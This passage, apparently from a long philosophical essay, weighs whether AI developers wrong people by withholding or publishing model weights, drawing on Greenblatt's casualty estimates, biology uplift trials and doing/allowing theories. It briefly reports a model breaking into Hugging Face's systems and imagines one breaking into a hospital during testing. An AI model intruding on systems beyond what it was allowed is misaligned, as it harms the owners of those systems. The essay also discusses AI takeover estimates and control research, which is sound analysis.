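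Omission bias and status quo bias usually favour the same choice, because keeping things as they are usually takes no action. But they can conflict. Baron and Ritov report that when people learned that preserving the status quo would require action, they favoured giving it up. Both biases favour withholding at a company that has always kept its weights private. But if a company routinely publishes every model, status quo bias would favour publishing the next one, even if it was much more dangerous than the last.

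The reversal test is a way to detect this bias. When people think increasing some quantity would make things worse, Bostrom and Ord ask whether decreasing it would make things better. People who reject both changes must explain why the present amount happens to be about right. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to proposals for raising human intelligence. Most people who think higher intelligence would have bad effects on society would also oppose lowering it, so they must explain why today's level is best.

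The present dispute is over how widely people can use a model, and access to two models was recently cut off for a time. In the summer of 2026, the White House flagged a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Export controls then forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reported. Someone who thinks publishing those models' weights would be a mistake can ask whether the world would be better off if the shutdown had been permanent. If so, their view is consistent, and they probably ought to oppose hosted access as well. If not, they need a reason to think that hosted access is close to the best level of access.

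One reason to think the present level of access is right is that somebody chose it on purpose. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument about the human body, that evolution has already tuned a trait to its best value. They answer that evolution favours reproduction, which is different from a good life. The same answer applies here, because a company that sells hosted access has set the level of access partly for revenue.

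A better reply is that publication, unlike a shutdown, can't be reversed, so a small chance of catastrophe can justify keeping the present level of access even if it is imperfect. Bostrom and Ord accept replies of this kind when the expected losses from a change outweigh the expected gains. They also admit that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, and the move from a monitored service to a file that anyone can copy is a large one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

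Their double reversal test suits selective access better than publication. If attackers acquired a new tool, a developer might let the rural hospitals use its private model to return to their earlier level of safety. A year later the tool might stop working, and the developer could cut the hospitals off, leaving them no safer than they were at the start. If that seems perverse, there was already a good case for admitting them before the tool appeared. The developer could cut them off because it hosts the model, but it could never recall published weights. Applying the test to publication therefore means assuming that publication can be undone, when its irreversibility is what worries cautious developers most.

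Both tests concern only consequences, so they challenge a developer's claim that publication would make the world worse, but not the claim, like the locksmith's, that it has no duty to give its property away.

### Is an AI company enough like a government?

Private people can give that reply, but Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* that governments cannot. They take as given some studies suggesting that executions deter murder, the leading one estimating that each execution prevents about eighteen murders. They then ask whether a state can decline to execute because an execution would be its own act, while the extra murders would be something it merely failed to prevent. Critics consider the studies highly suspect, but the moral argument can be considered without them.

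Sunstein and Vermeule's main point is that a government always has some policy. A state without the death penalty has chosen one set of laws over another, along with the deaths that predictably result. They imagine an absolute monarch who has defined murder, set the limits of self-defence and fixed the penalties. When her subjects kill each other, she claims the same freedom not to intervene that a private person has. Sunstein and Vermeule find this absurd because she set the rules under which the killing takes place.

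They allow that the distinction between acts and omissions may make sense for individuals. People who injure others usually show a worse character than people who fail to help. A general duty to help would also take away much of our freedom, and a rule that mostly leaves people alone may have better results overall. Officials cannot use these excuses. If citizens ask a police chief to act against domestic violence, she can hardly reply that they are infringing her liberty.

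An AI company is somewhere between the monarch and the private person. It writes rules for everyone who uses its service, decides which requests the model will refuse, and under selective access chooses who gets protection first. But it can't forbid others to build or publish a model, its customers can leave, and nobody pays it taxes in return for safety. How much it resembles the monarch therefore depends on how easily people can get round its decisions. A company with several equal competitors is closer to the private person. But if only one company has a model that can find certain flaws, and it decides which hospitals may use that model, it is much more like the monarch for as long as its lead lasts.

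Sunstein and Vermeule also mention an older exception that doesn't depend on the comparison with governments. Even a private person may have a duty to act if he created the danger. Someone who digs a pit in a footpath, for example, can't walk past when a neighbour falls in. When attackers use a company's hosted model, even a small company has helped to create the danger and can't call itself a bystander. A company that has never let anyone use its model, and doesn't run it on other people's systems, hasn't created such a danger.

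Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, rejects the argument even for real governments. She replies that a government's special duties do not make the murders it fails to deter morally equivalent to executions. If she is right, a company that resembled a government in every respect could still consider releasing a dangerous model worse than withholding a protective one. Sunstein and Vermeule say that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions only begins the analysis, since someone still has to compare the results. Their argument applies most directly to the officials whom the July letter addressed. When Washington considered a ban on Chinese models, allowing them was as much a policy choice as banning them.

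### Interests on both sides, and Amodei's answer

The most common objection to the July letter is that its signatories stood to gain. Tom's Hardware pointed out that none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Artzi (2026) examines the motives on each side in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Nvidia benefits when many firms train and run models and no single one is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Companies with closed models fear for their valuations, and academics like Artzi himself need open models for their research. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, finds the whole debate opportunistic.

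Because every side has interests at stake, those interests give no reason to prefer one side. They are a reason to trust the signatories most on claims that others can check, and least when they assert without evidence that openness will make everyone safer. Artzi also thinks the safety concerns are genuine. A model's refusals may not be foolproof, but he sees a difference between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet. When a model is closed, victims also have a developer to hold liable, as Hugging Face found after OpenAI's model broke into its systems.

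Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, giving biology as an example, and wanted such questions settled by testing before release.

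Neither side had measured what it was arguing about. The signatories were probably thinking mainly of software, and they may be right about it while Amodei is right about viruses. Testing can show how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but it can't easily show how many hospitals or researchers would have used the same model to protect people. A developer that tests only for danger will therefore learn very little about what people lose when it withholds a model.

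Amodei also conceded more than his critics noticed. If an open model without dangerous capabilities is a public good, as he says, then a company that withholds a harmless model is keeping a good from the public. He did not say whether any of Anthropic's own models would qualify. His disagreement with the critics is about dangerous models, whose publication would benefit some people and might kill others.

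### Missing a benefit and suffering a harm

A developer that withholds its model's weights may not have harmed the people who lose out. A runner who comes fourth loses a medal, but no one has harmed her. Similarly, someone who is no worse off than before the developer trained its model has missed a benefit, and critics need to show more than that to establish harm.

Suppose a small firm has a 10 per cent chance of suffering a successful cyberattack each year. A developer trains a model that would cut that chance to 6 per cent if the firm alone could use it, but withholds the model from everyone. The firm's risk stays at 10 per cent, so it misses a four-point reduction. Whether it can complain depends on whether it had any claim to the model.

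In the second case, the developer instead sells hosted access but turns the firm down. Some attackers get past the developer's checks, and the firm's chance of a successful attack rises to 12 per cent. That is two percentage points higher than before the model existed, so the firm can object without claiming any right to the model or its weights. Critics who say withholding has losers often have both firms in mind, but only the second has lost something it already had.

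But the firm's complaint doesn't obviously support openness. The developer could bring the figure back towards 10 per cent by withholding more, either by checking its customers more carefully or by closing the service. Publishing the weights would give the firm the model, if it could afford to run it, but would also give it to every attacker with no checks. Amodei and the signatories disagree about whether the figure would then be above or below 12 per cent.

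## Two views that set the distinction aside: compare outcomes, or ask who may decide

The difference between missing a benefit and suffering a harm matters only if making people less safe is worse than not making them safer. Some people think this is the wrong thing to argue about and would instead compare the expected results of publishing a model and withholding it, however those results come about. Others think we should first settle whether a company has the authority to make such a decision at all.

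### Two cousins in the bath

In 1975, James Rachels gave a classic argument against the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels meant the stories to match in every other respect, and most people struggle to see how Smith behaved worse than Jones. He concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, so when a typical killing is worse, some other factor must explain it.

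If Rachels is right, a developer can't excuse itself by saying that criminals attacked the hospital and it merely withheld a model that would have stopped them. Jonathan Bennett made a related point about people who reason that a disaster would have happened even if they had never existed. He thought only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem much like "I had nothing to do with it". A company that had the model and knew it would help can say only the first, while a company that never trained one can truthfully say the second.

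Bennett's remark removes an excuse, but it doesn't show that the company did wrong. The company may have had an excellent reason, such as protecting ten other hospitals that criminals would have attacked with the same model.

Warren Quinn's reply to Rachels, one of several described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is without it. The police may enter a home for reasons that would not justify an ordinary citizen's entry, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a citizen's. Since neither Smith nor Jones had any justification, their case can't show whether one of them would have needed a stronger one. Developers usually do have reasons, so the strength of justification required matters more for them. If publishing a model would kill 100 strangers and save 110, someone who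 only counts lives would accept the ten extra lives as reason enough, but Quinn might require far more if publishing counts as doing harm.

Shelly Kagan found another gap in the argument. Rachels must assume that a factor that makes no difference in one matched pair of cases makes no difference in any. That would follow if moral factors added up independently, but they may interact. If a lamp lights only when two switches are both on, pressing the second does nothing while the first is off, but the second switch still matters. Similarly, the malice that Smith and Jones share may hide a difference that would appear between two people who meant well.

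Frances Kamm doubts that even Smith and Jones are morally alike. If one man's death were the only way to bring the boy back to life, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

These replies are good enough to justify keeping the distinction. But a person can believe that killing is generally worse than letting die and still think that, when millions of lives are at stake, we should choose the option that leads to fewer deaths. It is therefore worth asking how many people would die under each option.

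### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, tried to weigh the two sides more explicitly than most. Greenblatt works on AI safety and worries most about humans losing control of very powerful AI. He wrote just after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, especially biological ones. He asked whether it would be bad for a model that capable to have open weights.

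He estimated that it would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open weights at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". He was comparing this with a world where no such model has open weights and hosted closed models have good safeguards against this kind of misuse, so the estimate does not directly measure the effect of withholding a model altogether.

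The figures don't quite fit together. A 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths gives

$$0.001 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000$$

deaths a year, which is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 per cent, or the average pandemic would have to be much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt does say that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the expected total. If nine in ten of these pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 730 million, the average would be 100 million, and a chance of 0.1 per cent would then give his figure. He also feared that an early attack with heavy press coverage might inspire imitators, as mass shootings have. His total is a defensible guess, but it depends on one or more of these additions.

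Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights could outweigh such a loss, which he valued at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, using $1 million to $10 million per life. To outweigh the loss, open weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent more than the same model would if offered only as a service.

He changed his verdict because AI itself might later do far more damage. He put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected takeover "and other sources" to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people. Researchers outside the companies could use open weights to study how to keep such systems under control, because they could retrain the model freely, remove its refusals and look inside it. Open models might also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He concluded that these benefits probably outweighed the deaths.

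### One part in 16,000

It is easy to work out how large the benefit would have to be. There are about 8 billion people, so an expected toll of 20 per cent is 1.6 billion deaths. One year of open weights costs 100,000, and

$$\frac{100{,}000}{1{,}600{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{16{,}000}.$$

Publication therefore breaks even if each year of it reduces the later danger by one part in 16,000, which would lower the expected toll from 20 per cent to 19.99875 per cent. With 30,000 deaths a year, a reduction of about one part in 53,000 would be enough. If the weights stayed equally dangerous for five years before defences caught up, publication would have to reduce the later danger by one part in 3,200 over the whole period.

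Because these fractions are so small, even a slight effect on the later danger could weigh heavily for or against publication. Greenblatt accepted that open weights might also help outsiders make AI more capable generally, which he thought was probably bad on balance. More speculatively, he suggested they might slow progress by cutting the largest companies' revenue. If publication reduced the later danger by one part in 1,000 on net, it would save 1.6 million lives on average, sixteen times the 100,000 deaths it would cause each year. An increase of the same size would add 1.6 million deaths to the 100,000.

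Nobody can measure the risk of an AI takeover that precisely, and people who study it disagree by much more than that. Greenblatt's verdict depends on whether open weights raise or lower this risk. No one has measured their effect, and he said he would not fully justify his view of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones.

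One commenter on the essay thought Greenblatt had overestimated the research benefit. The commenter found that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large models, V3 and R1, and were using much smaller models with 8 or 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Someone replied that people also used a model with 70 billion parameters, and predicted that they would move to bigger ones. One commenter's search is weak evidence, but it suggests an option that Greenblatt's estimate leaves out. If small models are good enough for most safety research, a developer could publish those and keep its largest model private. That would preserve most of the research benefit until small models became dangerous too.

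Greenblatt also suggested changes that would narrow the gap between publishing weights and withholding them. He guessed that removing dangerous virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that strict screening of orders for synthetic DNA could eliminate most of it at this level of capability. He also accepted that open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Someone who cares only about outcomes should compare all these arrangements, and the best may be neither full publication nor ordinary hosted access.

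Despite his verdict, he would not campaign for releases at this level, because they would cause many deaths for an uncertain benefit. He also didn't think people who worry mainly about losing control of AI should campaign against them. He expected his verdict to reverse once models could make AI research about one and a half times as fast, or could copy themselves and operate independently. An estimate made for mid-2025 models therefore can't simply be applied to later ones.

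### What later evidence says about biology

Greenblatt published his estimate on 9 June 2025. A few weeks later, researchers began the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

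Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

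AI helps beginners much more with answering questions than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on question sets relevant to biosecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports more generally that models give people a lot of useful information, but that their measured help across a whole attack remains low and uneven.

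The laboratory result was lower than specialists had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions from 77 people. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 5 per cent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 per cent, while people with a good forecasting record guessed 16 per cent. Greenblatt thought his figure was close to what experts in the field believed, so their error is a reason to be careful with it.

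But the trial doesn't refute him, because he was estimating what would happen if a model could significantly help amateurs, and the trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 mostly could not. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, counting laboratory accidents, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned the trial's result. They said it would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made success five times as likely.

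*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a separate survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, found a larger increase. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That increase of 1.2 percentage points isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 0.1, because he had in mind pandemics that kill about 30 million people. It would produce his 100,000 deaths a year if the average epidemic killed about 8 million. This agreement is rough, and the experts were judging capable models in general, so their answers don't show how much of the increase would come from open weights.

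The 2025 trial may also understate what newer models can do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. The re-examination found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 per cent. The models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

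The comparison has changed since 2025. Greenblatt imagined a world where nobody had released the weights of such a model. By November 2026, the developer Reflection could compare its Beam model with an existing open model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small pre-release trial that tested whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial measures marginal risk, so its result could be reassuring even if both models were dangerous.

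His calculation also assumes that hosted models have good safeguards. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research and Anthropic blocked them. But these cases don't show how many others Anthropic missed, and they involved scientists, while Greenblatt was mainly concerned with amateurs.

### Waiting for a small disaster

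Scott Alexander also compares outcomes, but pays more attention to how governments would react. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written a month after the July letter, he points out that the median incident in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism without state involvement killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack or a wave of hacking would frighten governments into banning open weights before anything much worse happened. He is neutral about open weights and sees little point in putting political effort into a ban now.

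Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so a small attack may not come in time to serve as a warning. A ban also wouldn't remove weights that people had already downloaded. His approach is safe only if the models available at the time of the first attack can't be used for a far worse one, even after people have learned to get more out of them.

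Greenblatt and Alexander care about many of the same consequences, but each relies on a guess about something no one has observed. A company deciding whether to publish a model also has to guess, and it has money at stake. So anyone who compares outcomes still has to ask whose guess should count.

### Permission to impose a risk

Greenblatt saw this problem in his own argument. He thought publishing weights at this level was probably good on balance, yet he called it a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to take without a legitimate and impartial third party. His example of such a party was a representative and reasonably informed citizens' assembly. The two opinions are consistent, because if a neighbour sold your house without asking and gave you twice what it was worth, you would be richer but could still object that the decision was yours to make.

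Philosophers of risk have tried to explain this kind of complaint. Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), begins with a right not to be put at risk by other people. If that right had no exceptions, nobody could drive a car. Hansson therefore allows an exception when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, but most people also benefit from the roads.

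Greenblatt's figures show how this differs from adding up lives. His figure of 100,000 deaths a year amounts to a risk of 1 in 80,000 for the average person. If the resulting research cut the later danger by one part in 1,000, it would lower that person's risk of dying from it by 1 in 5,000, so most people would gain. But a woman of ninety would bear the full 1 in 80,000 risk and probably die of something else before she benefited. She could ask what the arrangement offers her, and citing the total number of lives saved would not answer her.

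John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if the harm never happens, because it takes away safe options and so some of their control over their lives. He compares it to laying traps in a field. A walker who never steps on a trap has still lost safe paths across the field. A reckless release of model weights might likewise wrong people even if, by luck, no one ever used the model in an attack.

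Neither theory places the same requirement on withholding, because a developer that keeps an unused model to itself creates no new dangers and leaves any existing ones in place. Hansson's test does apply to hosted access as well as publication, because customers may endanger outsiders. The ethics of risk imposition can therefore explain why releasing a model requires some authority, but it still depends on the difference between creating a danger and leaving one in place.

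An argument that withholding also requires authority has to start from power. The town council needs authority to place its flood barrier because people on both banks depend on its decision and can't avoid it. A company that holds the only model able to protect certain hospitals is in a similar position, though the comparison is imperfect because the company owns its model, whereas the barrier belongs to the town.

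### Who could give permission

No existing body could speak for everyone a release affects. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) describes a closely related problem, the "political community deficit", in which no democratic body has the authority to decide which principles govern the behaviour of AI. Abiri is discussing the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, and grants that the company was serious and open about its reasoning. But he distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, because explaining decisions to the public does not give a company permission to make them.

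In 2023 Anthropic tried to involve the public by working with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a model. Their principles overlapped with the company's by about half. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's, and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri objects that Anthropic's 2026 constitution never mentions the experiment.

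Deciding on a release would be harder for such a group than writing principles. Its members would need to see evidence about dangerous abilities, and that evidence could not be published safely. And if 1,000 Americans approved a release, the weights would be just as available to people in other countries, who had no say. Governments have the same difficulty. The US restrictions of June 2026 came from an elected government, but most people whose access or safety they could affect had no vote in American elections.

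A company's refusal can also raise the question of who has the authority to decide. Abiri writes that in February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Abiri credits Anthropic for resisting, but argues that such questions should not depend on the moral strength of one chief executive. If that is true even of a refusal he respects, a company's good motives also can't settle whether it has the authority to withhold a model.

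In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a starting point that doesn't require a world assembly. First, every developer would publicly answer three questions. Who inside the company can stop a release, and who answers for allowing one? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? Each answer must include a named person, a date, a number and a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that no one has. Second, a contract would let an outside supervisor block certain actions, including the release of any model above a stated level of capability. The supervisor has to act before publication, because once the weights are public there is no company for it to work inside.

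Under this scheme, the outside supervisor could stop a company from publishing a model, but couldn't make it give access to those who lose out from withholding, such as rural hospitals. The scheme might even make companies more reluctant to help, if reviewers examined only the harm that followed releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise a similar danger in medicine, where a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They therefore want reviewers to judge how well someone made a decision and not just how it turned out. A record of decisions could also include refusals, with the name of the person who turned the hospitals away and the reason.

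### When a secret becomes a public matter

One objection is that companies keep secrets without asking anyone. A soft-drink maker doesn't need a vote to keep its recipe secret, although the secret affects rival firms and their customers. If people needed public authority for every choice that affected others, they could decide hardly anything for themselves.

This is a good objection to the idea that any effect on other people is enough, but it doesn't cover every secret. If the drink maker's chemists found that a preservative in every brand on the market slowly damaged the liver, few people would think the company had the right to keep that to itself, though it could still protect the recipe. The discovery is a public matter because it concerns a serious danger to people outside the company who have no practical way to learn of it or avoid it.

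The same test applies to models regardless of how much they cost or how advanced they are. A private model that writes slightly better advertisements is like the recipe, while one that finds dangerous flaws in water companies' software that no other model can find is more like the discovery. Even then, the public may have a claim only to the information about the flaws, since the developer can warn the water companies without giving them the model. The claim to the model itself is stronger if the developer can't check all the systems, or if the water companies can't safely show the developer their software.

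Such a claim would usually be temporary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research that puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and Alexander puts the gap at about six months. Once others can offer the same protection, the first developer's secret matters much less. But that developer has the most power over other people's safety in the first months, when outsiders are least likely to know what the model can do.

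The main weakness of the test is that someone outside the developer would have to know what its models can do, at least in confidence, to judge whether a secret had become a public matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues designed their first step so that a developer could reveal how it makes decisions without revealing those abilities. Customers may discover some of them through hosted access. If the developer withholds the model altogether, a water company may never learn that there was anything to ask for.

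Even above this threshold, withholding need not require the same permission as release. Zhang stresses that publication is irreversible, which supports requiring approval in advance. A developer that withholds could act first and justify the decision afterwards, as long as it had to justify it again at regular intervals. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents, whose instructions would expire on a set date unless a named person renewed them. Permission to withhold a protective model could last three months at a time. During an active attack, even a three-month review would be too slow, and the hospitals would need someone who could hear their case within days.

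## Whether withholding counts as doing, allowing or enabling harm

A rule that lets a developer withhold a model for three months at a time would be reasonable if withholding only allows harm, but much too lax if withholding does harm. People who judge decisions only by their outcomes can ignore this difference. Philosophers who think it matters disagree about how to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and some think enabling harm is a third category between the two.

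### Four versions of one attack

Suppose a developer trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's record system has a flaw that the model would have found. Criminals find it first and shut the system down, and a patient dies because her doctors can't see which drugs she is taking. The developer knew that hospitals were at risk and could have helped this one cheaply. The story has four versions:

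- Case A: the developer has locked the model away, and nobody uses it.
- Case B: the developer uses the model to repair its own software but gives no outsider access.
- Case C: the developer gives several banks access to the model and turns the hospital down.
- Case D: the hospital has used the model through the developer's service for a year, and the developer closes its account a month before the attack.

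The weights stay private in all four cases, but the developer withholds the model altogether only in A and B. The theories below come from arguments about drowning swimmers, runaway trolleys and hospital respirators. The verdicts on cases A to D are extrapolations from those theories, and the philosophers might reject some of these verdicts.

### Where the harm begins

Philippa Foot, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, distinguishes four ways a person can be related to the sequence of events that leads to a harm. An arsonist who sets a house alight initiates the sequence. Someone who pours petrol on a dying fire sustains it. Someone who wedges open a fire door enables it by removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and a neighbour who watches with a full extinguisher in her hand forbears to prevent it. Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm. She counts enabling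 and forbearing as allowing harm, even though wedging open a door is an action.

In all four versions of the hospital case, the criminals start the sequence that leads to the harm. The developer refrains from preventing it in A, B and C, and enables it in D by removing a barrier. Foot counts both as allowing harm, so on her account the developer allows it in every version.

Case D raises a problem of timing, because nobody was attacking the hospital when the developer closed its account. Warren Quinn made a similar point with the example of a man who usually fires up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man allows the death, although it seems odd to say that the neighbour is already in danger when he leaves. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, offers Foot the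 reply that the order of events doesn't matter as long as the sequence is suitably independent of the person's behaviour. But nobody can apply this reply with confidence until someone explains what kind of independence it requires.

Independence is doubtful in case C if the criminals turned to the hospital only because the banks had become too hard to break into. Even then, the banks only protected themselves and did not use the hospital as a shield. Similarly, if someone fires into a crowd, you may duck even though the bullet will hit the person behind you, but you may not pull that person in front of you.

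Foot explains the moral difference through rights. She thinks rights against interference (negative rights) usually take more to override than rights to help or goods (positive rights). In cases A to C, the developer has refused the hospital help but has not interfered with it. Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, objects that Foot supports her ranking with only a few examples. Following Alastair Norcross, Liu suggests that a right not to be poisoned may seem stronger than a right to be fed only because we already think killing is worse than letting die, which is what Foot was trying to explain.

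Liu's own explanation is that killing adds a further wrong: someone who dies loses her life and her control over it, whether others kill her or let her die, but a killer also intrudes on something that was hers to decide. Intrusion can be wrong even if it does no damage. Liu's example is a neuroscientist who tries to control someone's mind with a device that fails. The criminals intruded on the hospital in this sense, but the developer in cases A to C did not.

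### An action or an inaction

Quinn asks whether a person's most direct contribution to a harm is an action or an inaction. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* applies his test to a rescuer who is driving two injured men to hospital and passes a third, Charlie, who is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. The rescuer's driving contributes to Charlie's death only by explaining why he didn't stop to free Charlie. His most direct contribution is therefore an inaction, so he allows the death. Cases B and C work the same way. The developer acts when it repairs its own software or writes a letter refusing the hospital, but these actions matter to the patient only because they explain why the hospital had no model.

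In Case D, by contrast, the developer does harm on Quinn's test, because closing an account is an action and it leaves the hospital exposed. Quinn suggested that some withdrawals of help might need special treatment but never explained what that treatment would be.

The verdict on D could depend on the developer's billing software. The developer acts if accounts stay open until someone closes them, but only fails to renew if they lapse every month unless someone renews them. The hospital is equally exposed either way, and it is hard to believe that the developer does fatal harm under one billing system and only allows it under the other.

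Quinn also thinks people can do harm without moving, by letting an object they control cause it. In his example, a passenger sees someone tied to the tracks ahead and could stop the train, but lets it continue because he wants to reach his destination. In case B, engineers might notice during a test that their model was breaking into the hospital, and let it continue because they wanted the results. They would be doing harm in Quinn's sense by running the model, not by withholding it.

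Quinn defends the priority of negative rights by arguing that if others could rightly kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would in effect belong to the community rather than to him. This is a strong reason not to kill one patient to save two, but a weaker defence of a company's refusal to share a model, because requiring it to share would not take over anyone's body. Frances Howard-Snyder doubts that the argument favours negative rights at all, because she thinks it would work about as well for a scheme that ranked rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half.

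### What the hospital would have had anyway

Frances Kamm thinks two features can make letting someone die more acceptable than killing. The victim loses only life that he would have had with another person's help, and saving him would mean interfering with that person. She also thinks that some killings have both features, and that those killings are no worse than letting die.

Cases A to C have both features. D seems to have them too, because the hospital loses protection that the developer was providing. Kamm could therefore agree with Quinn that closing the account is an action and still judge it as leniently as a refusal.

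But the hospital had come to rely on the model. Suppose its yearly chance of suffering a successful attack was 10 per cent with its own security team and fell to 6 per cent with the model. The hospital then dismissed half the team, so when the developer closed the account the risk rose to 15 per cent. Four points of that nine-point rise come from losing protection the developer had supplied. The other five come from losing protection the hospital would have had if it had never dealt with the developer. Kamm's reasoning excuses the first loss much more easily than the second. Most of the difficulty would have disappeared if the developer had given the hospital enough notice to rehire its team.

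### Whose protection it was

Kamm's distinction between the hospital's own protection and the developer's leads to the question of who owns a barrier. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, discusses a boulder rolling towards Victor, who can't escape. A parked car would stop it, but Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard thinks Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, but allows it if the car is Bob's. If a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital immediately, Woollard thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's.

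Woollard's theory rests on the idea of imposition, which she explains in *The New Trolley Problem* with the example of a laptop. The laptop isn't really yours if other people may use it whenever they want, or if you must type out strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would burden you. People who take the laptop impose on you causally, and a duty to work for strangers imposes on you normatively. She argues that for anything to belong to someone, morality must usually forbid others to do harm to it and usually permit its owner to allow harm to others.

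To decide which has happened, Woollard traces the sequence of facts that connects a person's behaviour to the harm. The fact that Bob pushed a boulder would be part of that sequence. The mere absence of a barrier usually isn't, unless the barrier belonged to the victim or the victim had some claim to it besides needing it. In cases A to C, the developer is connected to the death only because its own model wasn't protecting the hospital, so the developer allows the harm.

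Case D depends on what the hospital was entitled to. Hosted access runs on the developer's computers, so closing the account looks like Bob driving off in his own car. Woollard doesn't treat that as equivalent to standing still, so the developer might need a better reason to close an account than to refuse one. But if the hospital had its own copy of the weights and the developer deleted it remotely, that would be like taking Victor's car. A hospital that holds the weights therefore has a stronger complaint about losing the model than one that rents access, even if both lose the same protection.

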